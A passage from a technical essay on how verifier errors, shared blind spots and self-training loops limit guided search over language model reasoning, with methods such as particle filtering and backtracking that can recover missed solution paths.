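Calling a verifier repeatedly helps a great deal if its errors change randomly from one call to the next. In the acceptance example, requiring two independent acceptances would raise the ceiling from 50% to 95%. But a second call doesn't help if the verifier always makes the same mistake about the same answer.

Different verifiers usually fall somewhere in between. If m scorers have errors with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the error of their average has variance

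σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

With ρ = 0.5, averaging eight scorers reduces the standard deviation by 25%, and no number of scorers can reduce it by more than 29%. The remaining error includes any tendency the scorers share to overrate a particular type of wrong solution.

Iyengar compared the two situations using eight language model judges. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge, and an answer passed if most calls accepted it. Majority voting makes the more common verdict even more likely. An answer with a 70% chance of being accepted on each call passes a nine-call vote about 90% of the time, and one with a 30% chance passes about 10% of the time.

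On GPQA, where fewer of the errors were shared, making nine calls instead of one reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased the acceptance of correct ones. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and final accuracy hardly changed. The extra votes removed some random disagreement but reinforced the shared mistakes. This resembles Buvanesh and colleagues' finding that repeated scoring reduces variance while bias levels off, except that here several models share the bias.

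Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, studied shared errors among models that solve problems rather than score solutions. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. On AIME 2024, a majority vote over 32 samples from one model got 43.3% of the problems right, while a vote among four different models, each answering once, got 70.0%. The test has only 30 problems, and some of the other models could have been better. But when Liu matched the groups for size and average accuracy, different models still beat repeated samples by 12.5 to 16.7 points.

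All four models gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3% of GPQA questions and no AIME problems. Some of the shared GPQA errors came from a common habit, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another. As a result, a unanimous answer was correct 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA. Liu's solvers shared more errors on GPQA, yet extra votes from Iyengar's judges helped more there, so how far errors are shared depends on the models and their role as well as the subject.

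Combining similar verifiers helps less than combining different ones. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), averaging verifiers from the same family improved accuracy by 1 to 3 points with eight candidates. A model trained to combine nine sets of verifier scores reached 52.3%, below the best single verifier's 59.3%. The weaker verifiers diluted the strongest one's signal, and the model had too little training data to learn reliable weights.

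## Why does the search not notice what it misses, and how can an outsider detect it?

A search's statistics don't show its blind spots because they come only from the steps the policy proposed and the scores the value model gave those steps. An outsider can detect a blind spot only with information the search didn't have, such as an answer key, a known solution or a differently trained model.

### What visit counts and averages measure

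In MCTS, the number of visits to a step depends on its prior and on the values the guide gives to positions below it. A low count therefore shows that the guide rated the step poorly, but it isn't independent evidence that the step is poor.

Averaging more of the value model's estimates does not remove their bias. Suppose solutions that begin with a certain step succeed 60% of the time, but the model's estimates for positions after that step average 0.4. More visits only narrow the error bars around 0.4, as with biased rollouts in games.

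A search can measure some of its verifier's errors, but these are the less harmful ones. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) analyses searches that return to an earlier point when a verifier judges that the current branch cannot lead to a solution. If the verifier wrongly continues down such a branch, the wasted time appears in the search's step count, and an exhaustive search can still find the solution later. If it wrongly abandons a branch that does contain solutions, the search loses all of them and has no record that they were there.

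An exact check on final answers reveals a failure when no solution passes, but it doesn't show whether the policy never generated the right step or the verifier discarded it.

### Random and shared failure

Repeating the search fixes only random misses. The table uses the earlier example of a beam search that keeps a valid path to the end 46% of the time. The middle row shows a case where the search always fails on 40% of problems and fails only by chance on the rest.

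| Type of failure | One run succeeds | Two runs both fail | At least one of ten runs succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 46% | 29% | 99.8% |
| 40% of problems always fail | 46% | 43% | 60% |
| The same 54% always fail | 46% | 54% | 46% |

Two runs on each of many problems are enough to distinguish these cases if the observer has an answer key. Without one, the observer can see only whether the runs agree, which happens when a problem is easy but also when the guide makes the same mistake every time.

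Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such repeated mistakes on factual questions, without any search. They called an error self-consistent if a model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

One of the detectors tested measures how much the samples differ in meaning. On science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.88 at separating inconsistent errors from correct answers, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.46 for self-consistent errors. That drop follows almost by definition, because self-consistent errors are the ones that don't vary. But a detector based on the probability of the answer also fell, from 0.82 to 0.63, which doesn't follow from the definition.

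### How a policy and its verifier come to share errors

A verifier is a better check on a policy if the two make different mistakes. They can make the same mistakes for three common reasons. They may have learned from similar text, so a method that is rare in textbooks is unfamiliar to both. They may start as copies of the same model. Yu and colleagues, for example, trained their value models from their policies. Or the verifier's labels may come from the policy's rollouts, which give a sound step a bad label if the policy can't finish the solution from there.

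All three apply in an experiment from *B-STaR* (2024), a study of self-training. The policy was Mistral-7B, a small model, fine-tuned on mathematics. A version with more of the same fine-tuning wrote eight completions from each step, which gave about 270,000 labels for training a PRM, also built from Mistral-7B. If Mistral-7B is bad at finishing solutions that use the identity, the policy will probably propose it rarely and the PRM will probably score it low.

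Shared errors affect wrong answers and missed steps differently. Suppose the policy gives a wrong answer on 20% of problems, and the verifier would accept a wrong answer on 20% of problems. The verifier then accepts a wrong answer on 4% of all problems if the two sets are independent, and on 20% if they are the same.

The search can use a good step only if the policy proposes it and the verifier keeps it. If each fails on 20% of problems, the search loses the step on 36% of problems when the failures are independent, but on only 20% when they coincide. So for given error rates, shared failures don't make the search miss more good steps, but they do make the misses harder to detect, because the verifier's low score seems to confirm the policy's low prior.

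### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after the analysis accounted for company and architecture.

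Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often models agree on wrong answers, since some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. But this agreement can make majority voting less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

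Different models also make similar errors when questions are not multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Repeated estimates from one model scattered almost independently around that model's average for the question. But the average errors of two models were correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. On one set of questions, averaging 15 models did not reduce the bias at all, while independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of 3.9. For forecasts of real events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

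Pairwise figures like these can't show how often all the models in a group fail together. Suppose there are four equally common types of problem and two groups of three models. In the first group, all three models fail on type 1, and a different model fails alone on each of the other types. In the second, no model fails on type 1, and a different pair fails on each of the other types. In both groups, every model fails half the time and every pair has a correlation of zero. But all three fail together on 25% of problems in the first group and never in the second.

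Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and measures the joint failures of 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the MATH-500 problems tested, compared with 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of these may not be real failures, because an error in the answer key or the grading program can make every model appear wrong.

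These studies compare models that answer questions. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models judge each other's solutions, which is closer to what happens in a search. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured the verifier's gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the earlier resampling example, the verifier raised accuracy from 5% to 50%, a gain of 45 percentage points.

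Judging solutions improved results least when a model judged its own and most when it judged those of another model family. Models accepted each other's wrong answers more often when their solutions were more similar. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers but better at judging solutions from other families.

Asking a newer model to check its reasoning again may add little, because newer models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The mistakes that remain after such checks are probably the ones the model is worst at recognising.

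Other evidence suggests that a second model can still help a lot. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with the high agreement that Kim and colleagues found, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also included those that the larger model got right or answered inconsistently. A second model can therefore get many of the first model's missed questions right, even if it often makes the same error when it is wrong.

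### When the search trains its own guides

If the results of a search also train the next policy and value model, a missed path can affect later searches. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, describe such a loop for problems with known answers:

1. The current policy and value model run a tree search on each problem.
2. The program removes branches that never reached a final answer and checks the remaining answers.
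3. The policy trains on the correct solutions.
4. The value model trains on nodes that lie on or next to a correct solution. A step counts as correct if some path below it in the tree reached the right answer.
5. The new policy and value model start the next round.

A branch that the search never visits provides no training data for the policy or the value model. A branch that it visits too few times can do more harm, because the data it provides can be misleading. If the search solves the problem using the quadratic but its few attempts after the identity all fail, the value model learns to treat the identity as a wrong step, just as a PRM does from failed rollouts.

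rStar-Math, which Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *rStar-Math*, runs a similar loop for four rounds on 747,000 mathematics problems. At each step, it takes the two candidates with the highest values in the tree as good examples and the two with the lowest as bad ones, provided that the good ones led to a correct answer and the bad ones to a wrong answer. A model trained on these pairs helps direct the search from the third round on, so its preferences influence which examples the next version learns from. Guan and colleagues warn that a search with too little exploration can assign misleading values, such as a high value for a poor step.

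rStar-Math also has the policy write Python code with each step and discards the step if the code doesn't run. This removes many bad steps, but it could also remove a sound idea that came with faulty code. An answer key determines the reward for finished solutions in every round, which limits how far the models can reinforce their own mistakes.

We can calculate when such a loop makes a rare step rarer. Suppose the policy starts 2% of its solutions with the identity and 98% with the quadratic, and 60% of those starting with the quadratic are correct. The next policy copies the proportions of the two first steps among the correct solutions.

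| Success rate after the identity | Identity's share at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.17% | 0.014% |
| 60% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 90% | 2% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

The loop strengthens a rare method that works well when the policy tries it, and nearly eliminates one that the policy hasn't learned to finish. The calculation assumes that success rates stay the same, although training would normally change them. If the search solved any problems that only the identity can solve, they would also raise the identity's share.

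### Do blind spots shrink over training rounds?

rStar-Math offers the best evidence that they can. The share of training problems it solved rose from 60% in the first round to 90% in the fourth, and from 21% to 81% for olympiad-level problems. The policy, the scorer and the training data all changed over those rounds, so the totals don't show which part improved. A more specific comparison kept the first-round policy and replaced only the scorer. Accuracy on MATH then rose from 75.2% with the first scorer to 87.0% with the fourth. The policy was the same, so the later scorer must have been better at using what that policy could already write.

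ReST-MCTS had more mixed results over two rounds. The table shows the policy's accuracy on MATH and its average accuracy across MATH, a test of science questions, and a test of Chinese exam questions.

| Starting model | MATH: start, round 1, round 2 | Average: start, round 1, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.8%, 31.4%, 34.3% | 24.8%, 27.6%, 29.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3%, 31.1%, 24.4% | 22.3%, 24.8%, 26.5% |
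| SciGLM-6B | 25.2%, 24.9%, 23.9% | 33.6%, 33.8%, 35.9% |

All three averages rose, but two of the models ended with lower scores on MATH than they started with, although they trained mostly on mathematics problems.

Other work has found that the training data also becomes narrower. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) reports that when models train on their own correct solutions, hard problems and unusual wording become rarer with each round. According to *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (2024), solutions to the harder problems can eventually nearly disappear. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reviews studies in which single-attempt accuracy rose while the variety of solutions and performance on unfamiliar problems fell, so a team that tracked only single-attempt accuracy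 would see steady progress and miss these losses.

Without a reliable check, the loop can get worse even on its main measure. R-Zero trains a model on questions that another copy of the model writes, using majority votes instead of an answer key. In *Questioning the Questions* (2026), the model's average mathematics score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 34.6 by the tenth, below the untrained model's 46.2. R-Quest, a version that also accounts for whether the questions are valid, scored above R-Zero's peak in all ten rounds.

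None of these figures directly counts the steps the search misses. A training problem counts as solved if any method works, so solving 90% of problems with the usual methods would reveal little about whether the search can find unusual methods. The Go program KataGo did not learn to judge circular groups reliably from ordinary self-play, and its developers had to add such positions to its training themselves.

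### Comparing with repeated sampling at equal cost

The easiest way to test a guide is to run the same policy without it. Repeated sampling and the guided search are run on the same problems with the same amount of computation, and an answer key is used to determine which problems each solves. The search's total has to include the computation used for discarded candidates and for the verifier. Matching only the number of finished solutions, as Yu and colleagues did, gives the search more computation.

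An outsider should compare the search with sampling problem by problem. If each method solves 350 of 500 problems, there could still be 40 that only sampling solved and 40 that only the search solved. Running the search ten more times on the 40 that only sampling solved would show which of those misses were random. If the search had a 46% chance of solving a problem in each run, it would fail all ten times only 0.2% of the time.

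If the search repeatedly fails on a problem that sampling solves, that is good evidence of a blind spot in the guidance, but it doesn't show which step went wrong. The comparison also can't reveal steps that the policy almost never writes, because both methods use the same policy. If the test checks only final answers, sampling may get credit for lucky guesses.

### Completing pruned branches

A tester can find where the guide went wrong by saving the partial solutions that the search pruned and having a model complete them. If some completions reach the right answer, the search probably pruned a valid partial solution. The tester can complete a random sample rather than all of them. If 1% of the pruned partial solutions are valid, a sample of 300 will contain at least one valid one about 95% of the time.

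As with rollout labels, each branch needs enough completions to detect that it is valid. If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time from a valid branch, it needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The completer should preferably not be the model that supplied the verifier's labels, because it would fail on the same branches that its labels trained the verifier to reject.

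Completing some of the surviving branches as well provides a baseline. If pruned and surviving branches succeed equally often, the scores contributed nothing at that stage. Pruning a valid path isn't necessarily a serious error, because another may have survived. The test can also produce false alarms when a completer reaches the right answer from a wrong step, and it can't assess steps that the policy never proposed.

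### Inserting a known correct step

A tester who already knows a good solution can insert its first step into the tree. For the cubes problem, this would be the identity x³ + y³ = (x + y)³ − 3xy(x + y). The tester records the probability the policy gives the step, its rank among the search's own candidates, and how often the policy finishes correctly from it, then inserts the next step of the known solution and repeats the measurements. These measurements can show whether the policy rarely proposes a step, the verifier underrates it, or the policy can't complete the solution from it.

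A textbook's wording may be unusual for both models, so the tester should also try versions in the policy's own style and add up the probabilities of the different wordings. The tester can also score a false version of the step as a control, such as the identity with a plus sign in place of the minus. If the verifier scores the false version as high as the correct one, a high score for the correct one doesn't show that the verifier detected sound mathematics.

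Unlike the comparison with repeated sampling, this test can find steps that the policy would almost never write. But it covers only known solutions. If those are mostly conventional, the policy and verifier may pass easily and still miss less common methods.

### Adding a second guide of different origin

A new problem has no answer key or known solution, but a second verifier can still score the same candidates, preferably one from another developer and with labels from another source. Candidates that the two verifiers rank very differently are worth completing or showing to a person.

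A second verifier reveals fewer of the first one's errors when the two tend to make the same errors. Suppose each underrates the valid path on 20% of problems. If their errors are independent, the second verifier rates the path correctly on 80% of the problems where the first underrates it. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it does so on only 40%. Both verifiers underrate the path on the other 60%, so their agreement doesn't prove that the search missed nothing.

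Tan and colleagues tested how the choice of a second model affects how well self-consistent errors can be detected. They trained small classifiers on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote the answers, and of a second model that read them. On science questions, a classifier using only Qwen2.5-7B's activations scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised the score to 0.836 with one from the same family and 0.845 with one from the Llama family. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, the scores were 0.869 for the same family and 0.879 for Llama. In this test, using a larger second model raised the score more than using one from a different family.

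Disagreement between verifiers may be better at exposing wrong solutions than missed good ones. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which most of the solutions that verifiers disagreed about were wrong, which suggests that the verifiers that accepted them were too lenient. A second verifier also can't score a step that isn't in the tree. To find missing steps, the tester needs a second policy to generate its own solutions, whose steps can then go through the insertion test.

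### Attributing each failure

When a search fails on a problem with a known answer, the tester can combine these methods to work out why. If the search finished a correct solution but didn't choose it, the failure was in acceptance. Otherwise, the tester looks for the earliest stage at which no valid path survived, because once a beam search loses its last valid path, it will usually have no valid candidates at later stages either. If the policy proposed a valid path at that stage and the verifier discarded it, the cause was pruning. If the policy proposed no valid path, the cause was the policy.

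Yu and colleagues used a similar method to attribute most of their beam search's failures to pruning. It is less clear how to apply this method to MCTS, which doesn't discard branches permanently. One solution is to give a neglected valid branch a fixed number of extra visits and see whether the search then solves the problem.

The attribution is only as reliable as the completer that identifies valid paths. It also finds only the earliest cause of a failure, so the tester has to restore the discarded path and let the search continue to find out whether it would have failed later anyway.

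## Which changes to the search recover missed paths?

Different changes to the search address omitted steps, pruning errors and unreliable scores. Some changes only reduce the effect of chance, while others can also recover a path that the policy and value model miss in every run.

### Noise at the root

In training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root, so that moves with low priors sometimes get visits. The new prior of a move is

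(1 − ε) · P + ε · η

where P is the policy's prior, η is the move's random share of the noise, and ε sets how much the noise counts. The shares add up to 1, and usually a few moves get most of the total. This is known as Dirichlet noise.

Suppose ε is 0.25 and the noise gives the identity a share of 0.3. Its prior rises from 0.02 to 0.09, and in the first PUCT example its first visit comes after about 60 rounds instead of 1,000. If the noise all goes to other moves, the identity's prior falls to 0.015 and its first visit comes after about 1,700 rounds. Noise therefore makes more sense in training, where each kind of move eventually gets a large share of the noise and a success can change the policy, than in a single search for one answer. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (2023) attributes some of a tic-tac-toe program's improvement to such noise,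 but supports this explanation with examples rather than a statistical test.

When a search relies on a learned model, exploring away from the policy can also make the model's errors more harmful. MuZero learns its own model of how a game responds to each move. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) compared planning with this model to planning with the true rules. In all but one of the games and control tasks, planning with the learned model fell further behind when the search gave every move the same prior, probably because the search then reached more positions unlike those in training.

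In a search over language model reasoning, noise can only redistribute visits among the steps that the policy has already written.

### Sampling without replacement

Gumbel MuZero, which Danihelka and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts its search from a sample of distinct moves. *MiniZero* (2023) explains that the program draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution for each move, adds it to the logarithm of the move's prior, and takes the k moves with the highest totals. This is equivalent to sampling k moves from the policy without replacement.

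Suppose a program can list ten openings to the cubes problem. The policy gives the quadratic 90%, the identity 2%, and each of the other eight 1%. Eight draws with replacement include the identity 15% of the time, because most of them repeat the quadratic. Drawing without replacement raises this to about 93%.

The search then divides its rounds by sequential halving. With 24 rounds, it could give all eight moves one round each, the best four another two each, and the best two another four each. It ranks the moves by a combination of the Gumbel number, the log prior and the average value. The search evaluates an unlikely move in the sample immediately, whereas PUCT might not evaluate it for hundreds of rounds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore describes the method as especially attractive when the search has few rounds.

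The resulting policy provably improves on the prior under certain assumptions. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) includes reliable value estimates among them. If the value model consistently underrates the identity, the search can still drop it at the first cut.

The advantage also depends on the moves being different, but sampling without replacement from a language model may return eight wordings of the same quadratic.

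### Prompts and policies that favour other methods

Prompting the policy to list several methods and then start a solution with each could be a more direct way to get different steps. If this raised the identity's probability from 2% to 20%, eight samples would miss it 17% of the time instead of 85%. Adding a second policy trained on different data could have the same effect.

The evidence for this is indirect. Lee and colleagues found that sets of solutions using more approaches had higher coverage, and Liu found that voting across different models worked better than voting across repeated samples from one model. Neither experiment tested proposals inside a guided search.

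In such a search, a PRM trained on one policy may misjudge the steps of another. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits the error into two parts:

score − q₂ = (score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Here q₁ is the chance that the policy behind the PRM's training labels finishes correctly, and q₂ is the same chance for the policy now in use. Suppose that after the identity step, q₁ is 0.05 and q₂ is 0.60. A PRM that learned q₁ perfectly scores the step 0.05, which is 0.55 too low for the new policy. The search would then prune the step that the new policy was added to supply, so a new policy may also need a new scorer.

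### Particle filtering

Particle filtering replaces the fixed cutoff of beam search with a random draw. *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that keeps N partial solutions, called particles. The policy extends each particle by one step, a PRM scores the results, and the search draws N of them with replacement, favouring those with higher scores, so a particle may be drawn several times or not at all.

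In the earlier beam search example, the policy had to cube the roots of the quadratic. Suppose the eight candidates score 0.88, 0.86, 0.81, 0.79, 0.78, 0.76, 0.75 and 0.74, and only those at 0.81 and 0.79 are correct. A beam that keeps two loses both. One resampling step works as follows:

1. The search raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which is the softmax rule that Puri and colleagues use. The probabilities range from 13.6% for the top candidate to 11.8% for the last, and the two correct ones have 12.7% and 12.4%.
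2. It makes eight draws. Each has a 25% chance of picking a correct candidate, so all eight miss about 10% of the time.
3. The policy writes one new step for each of the eight particles drawn, including separate continuations for any duplicates.

The correct expansion survives 90% of the time, although its scores haven't changed. Random draws also lose good candidates by chance. A particle with an average weight gets no copy about a third of the time. Systematic resampling reduces this loss by laying the probabilities end to end on a line and picking eight equally spaced points from a random start. Any candidate with a probability of at least one in eight is sure to survive, including the correct one at 12.7%.

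A valid path is less likely to survive a scoring error that persists from step to step. Suppose one of eight particles is valid but always scores 0.6, while the others always score 0.9. Under the softmax rule, its expected share falls from 12.5% to about 0.7% after ten resampling steps, because the penalty applies again at each step. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyse a version that divides each score by the previous one. A constant underestimate then counts only once, and the share stays near 9%.

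### How much does resampling gain?

Puri and colleagues compared methods on MATH-500 with a budget of 64 solutions. In the table, weighted best-of-64 combines the scores of solutions that share an answer, and the parallel beams are separate beam searches that don't compete with each other.

| Policy | Single attempt | Weighted best-of-64 | Parallel beams | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
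| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 47.8% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

If the system stores shared beginnings, particle filtering generates about as much text as best-of-64, but it needs more PRM calls because it scores every step. The gains are large for the general models and small for the mathematics models.

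The comparison left out ordinary beam search. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) included it. Across two policies and four sets of 128 problems, particle filtering beat beam search four times, tied once and lost three times. Each problem is worth 0.8 points, so these results don't establish a clear advantage.

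Averages could also hide problems on which resampling lowers accuracy. Golowich and colleagues ran particle filtering and best-of-32 a hundred times on each MATH-500 problem, with a small Qwen policy. Particle filtering was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems. This is stronger evidence for resampling than a higher average, but best-of-32 chose its answers with the same PRM, so the comparison can't reveal mistakes that both methods share.

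Golowich and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. They compare the method's output with the ideal one, in which each correct solution appears in proportion to the policy's probability for it. The difference between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

√(H² · A · (D + 1) / N)

H is the number of steps, and N is the number of particles. A is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the true chance of success, and D measures how far the scores distort the distribution of partial solutions. The theorem assumes that A and D are finite and that the final reward is exact.

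For 20 steps with A = 2 and D = 1, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 would take 160,000 particles. That is far more than anyone uses, so the bound is of little use for predicting accuracy with 32 particles, but it does show what makes the task hard. If a problem can be solved only with the identity, and the identity's prior is 2%, choosing it raises the chance of success fiftyfold. A is then at least 50, so the same guarantee takes at least 25 times as many particles as with A = 2.

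When Golowich and colleagues made the PRM's scores more extreme on ten problems, accuracy often rose along with the measured distortion, which conflicts with the theory. They suspect that extreme scores help the search remove wrong partial solutions more effectively, but also make it lose some types of correct solution. That would suit a user who needs any correct answer, but not one who wants the search to keep unusual methods.

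### When the particles become copies

Particle filtering works much less well if one particle gets nearly all the weight. The effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread, and is calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the particles' squared probabilities. It equals N, the number of particles, when all particles are equally likely, and 1 when a single particle has all the weight.

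When scores lie between 0 and 1, the softmax rule can make one particle at most 2.7 times as likely as another, and the effective sample size can't fall below about 79% of N, the number of particles. Yet Giannone and colleagues report frequent collapses and intervene when the effective sample size falls to half of N. Their scores must therefore enter the softmax on a wider scale, such as log-odds. A wrong step scored 0.99 among seven steps scored 0.6 gets 90% of the draws on the log-odds scale, compared with 17% on the 0-to-1 scale.

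Giannone and colleagues found that PRMs tend to score early steps well above their real chance of success. Their method, entropic particle filtering, flattens the probabilities during the first half of the search whenever the effective sample size is low. The table shows average accuracy over budgets of 2 to 32 on two AIME competitions of 30 problems each.

| Policy and test | Best-of-N | Beam search | Particle filtering | Entropic version |
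|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 7.2% | 8.4% | 9.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 20.2% | 14.0% | 21.6% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 3.6% | 7.4% | 4.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 15.8% | 16.2% | 19.8% | 25.1% |

The entropic version was clearly better than ordinary particle filtering in three of the four rows. With optional lookahead, the search generates one further step for each particle and multiplies the particle's weight by that step's score. This takes extra computation, but on AIME 2024 the entropic version with lookahead matched the one without it while using a quarter to a half as many particles. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reduce overconfidence but can't correct "a consistently inaccurate signal."

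Another option is to resample less often. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes methods that resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, then propose random changes to the surviving particles to make them differ again.

### Backtracking with imperfect scores

Particle filtering never returns to a partial solution once it has dropped every copy. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small errors grow when a search can't go back, then presents a search that can.

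Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a solution is a string of the letters a, b and c, and it is correct if it contains no c. The verifier is exact except that it overrates any string ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε. A sampler that picks each letter in proportion to the policy's probability times the verifier's score should choose a and b equally often, but with ε = 0.1 it chooses a 52.4% of the time. Over 100 letters, this gives about 52 a's instead of 50, which could easily be chance. Over 10,000 letters, it gives about 5,240 instead of 5,000, while chance variation is only about 50. Every string is still correct, but almost none has as even a mix of a's and b's as a typical correct string. They prove that the sampler's error grows at least in proportion to ε√H, where H is the string's length, until it reaches a constant level.

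Their method, VGB, takes a random walk on the tree of partial solutions. At each move it stays put with a probability of one half. Otherwise it chooses between adding a step and deleting the last one:

- The weight for adding a step is the policy's probability for that step times the score of the longer solution.
- The weight for deleting the last step is the score of the current solution.

If the verifier overrates a partial solution, the walk enters it too often but is also more likely to turn back. These effects balance in the long run, so errors in the intermediate scores don't change how often the walk is at each complete solution. That depends only on the solution's probability under the policy and its final reward.

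The main theorem makes two assumptions. The final reward must be exact, and every unfinished solution's score must be within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value, in either direction. The walk then gets as close as desired to the ideal distribution over complete solutions, after a number of moves that grows roughly as

H² · (1 + ε)⁴

The error no longer grows with length, but the walk may stop at an unfinished solution and have to start again. This raises the total computation to about H³, or H² with a small change to the walk. Particle filtering can run its particles in parallel and needs only about H rounds.

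Backtracking can therefore recover a path that the verifier underrates in every run, as long as the error isn't too large. If a score can be wrong by a factor of 10, the last term in the formula is 10,000. If a valid path has a score of 0, the assumption fails and the walk never enters that path. Backtracking also can't recover paths that the policy can't write, because the ideal distribution doesn't contain them.

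Learned scores may not meet such a strict limit everywhere. A second theorem requires only that the ratio of score to true value and its inverse are both moderate on average over correct solutions. It doesn't need an exact final reward, but the computation required grows with H⁵, and the theorem gives a weaker guarantee that most correct solutions keep at least a reasonable fraction of their proper probability.

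Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on small tasks rather than mathematical reasoning. In one task, a small model had to complete strings of balanced brackets. For the same number of policy calls, no setting of the two baseline methods produced completions that were both more accurate and more varied than VGB's. On most tasks, though, VGB's benefits came with extra computation.

### Are the scores uncertain where they are wrong?

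A search could prune less aggressively if it could identify unreliable scores. To identify them, Yu, Li and Wang gave a value model ten slightly different output layers in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025). Each layer contains fixed random numbers that it is trained to offset. The layers should agree on partial solutions like those in the training data, but the random numbers make them differ on unfamiliar ones.

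The search chooses each survivor by drawing a new random mixture of the ten layers, scoring every candidate with it and keeping the best. This sometimes keeps a candidate whose score is low but uncertain. The table shows coverage on GSM8K with Mistral 7B.

| Complete solutions | Repeated sampling | Ordinary value model | Uncertainty-aware search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
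| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

The new method lost some of the advantage when generating one solution but almost matched repeated sampling when generating 16. It also used far more computation, because the comparison again matched only the number of finished solutions. Yu and colleagues say that uncertainty alone was ineffective on the harder MATH problems.

The improvement doesn't prove that the model is uncertain where it is wrong. In the earlier study by the same three researchers, nearly random selection also kept valid paths more often. A fair control would add the same amount of noise to every candidate's score, regardless of uncertainty. One comparison suggests that randomness causes part of the improvement. When Yu and colleagues added the uncertainty to each score and kept the highest totals, the search did worse than one that ignored uncertainty.

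*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty without retraining the PRM. The method scores each step several times with random parts of the network switched off (dropout) and measures how much the scores vary. The search runs extra scoring passes on uncertain candidates that might compete with the best reliable one.

In one example, a wrong step scored 0.85 and a correct one 0.76, but the wrong step's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.18, compared with 0.03 for the correct step. Across 50 problems, the scores also varied more when the solutions came from a policy unlike the one that generated the PRM's training data. This shows that dropout can detect unfamiliar text. It is weaker evidence that dropout can detect individual errors. Testing that would require checking many labelled steps to see whether the wrong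 scores vary most.

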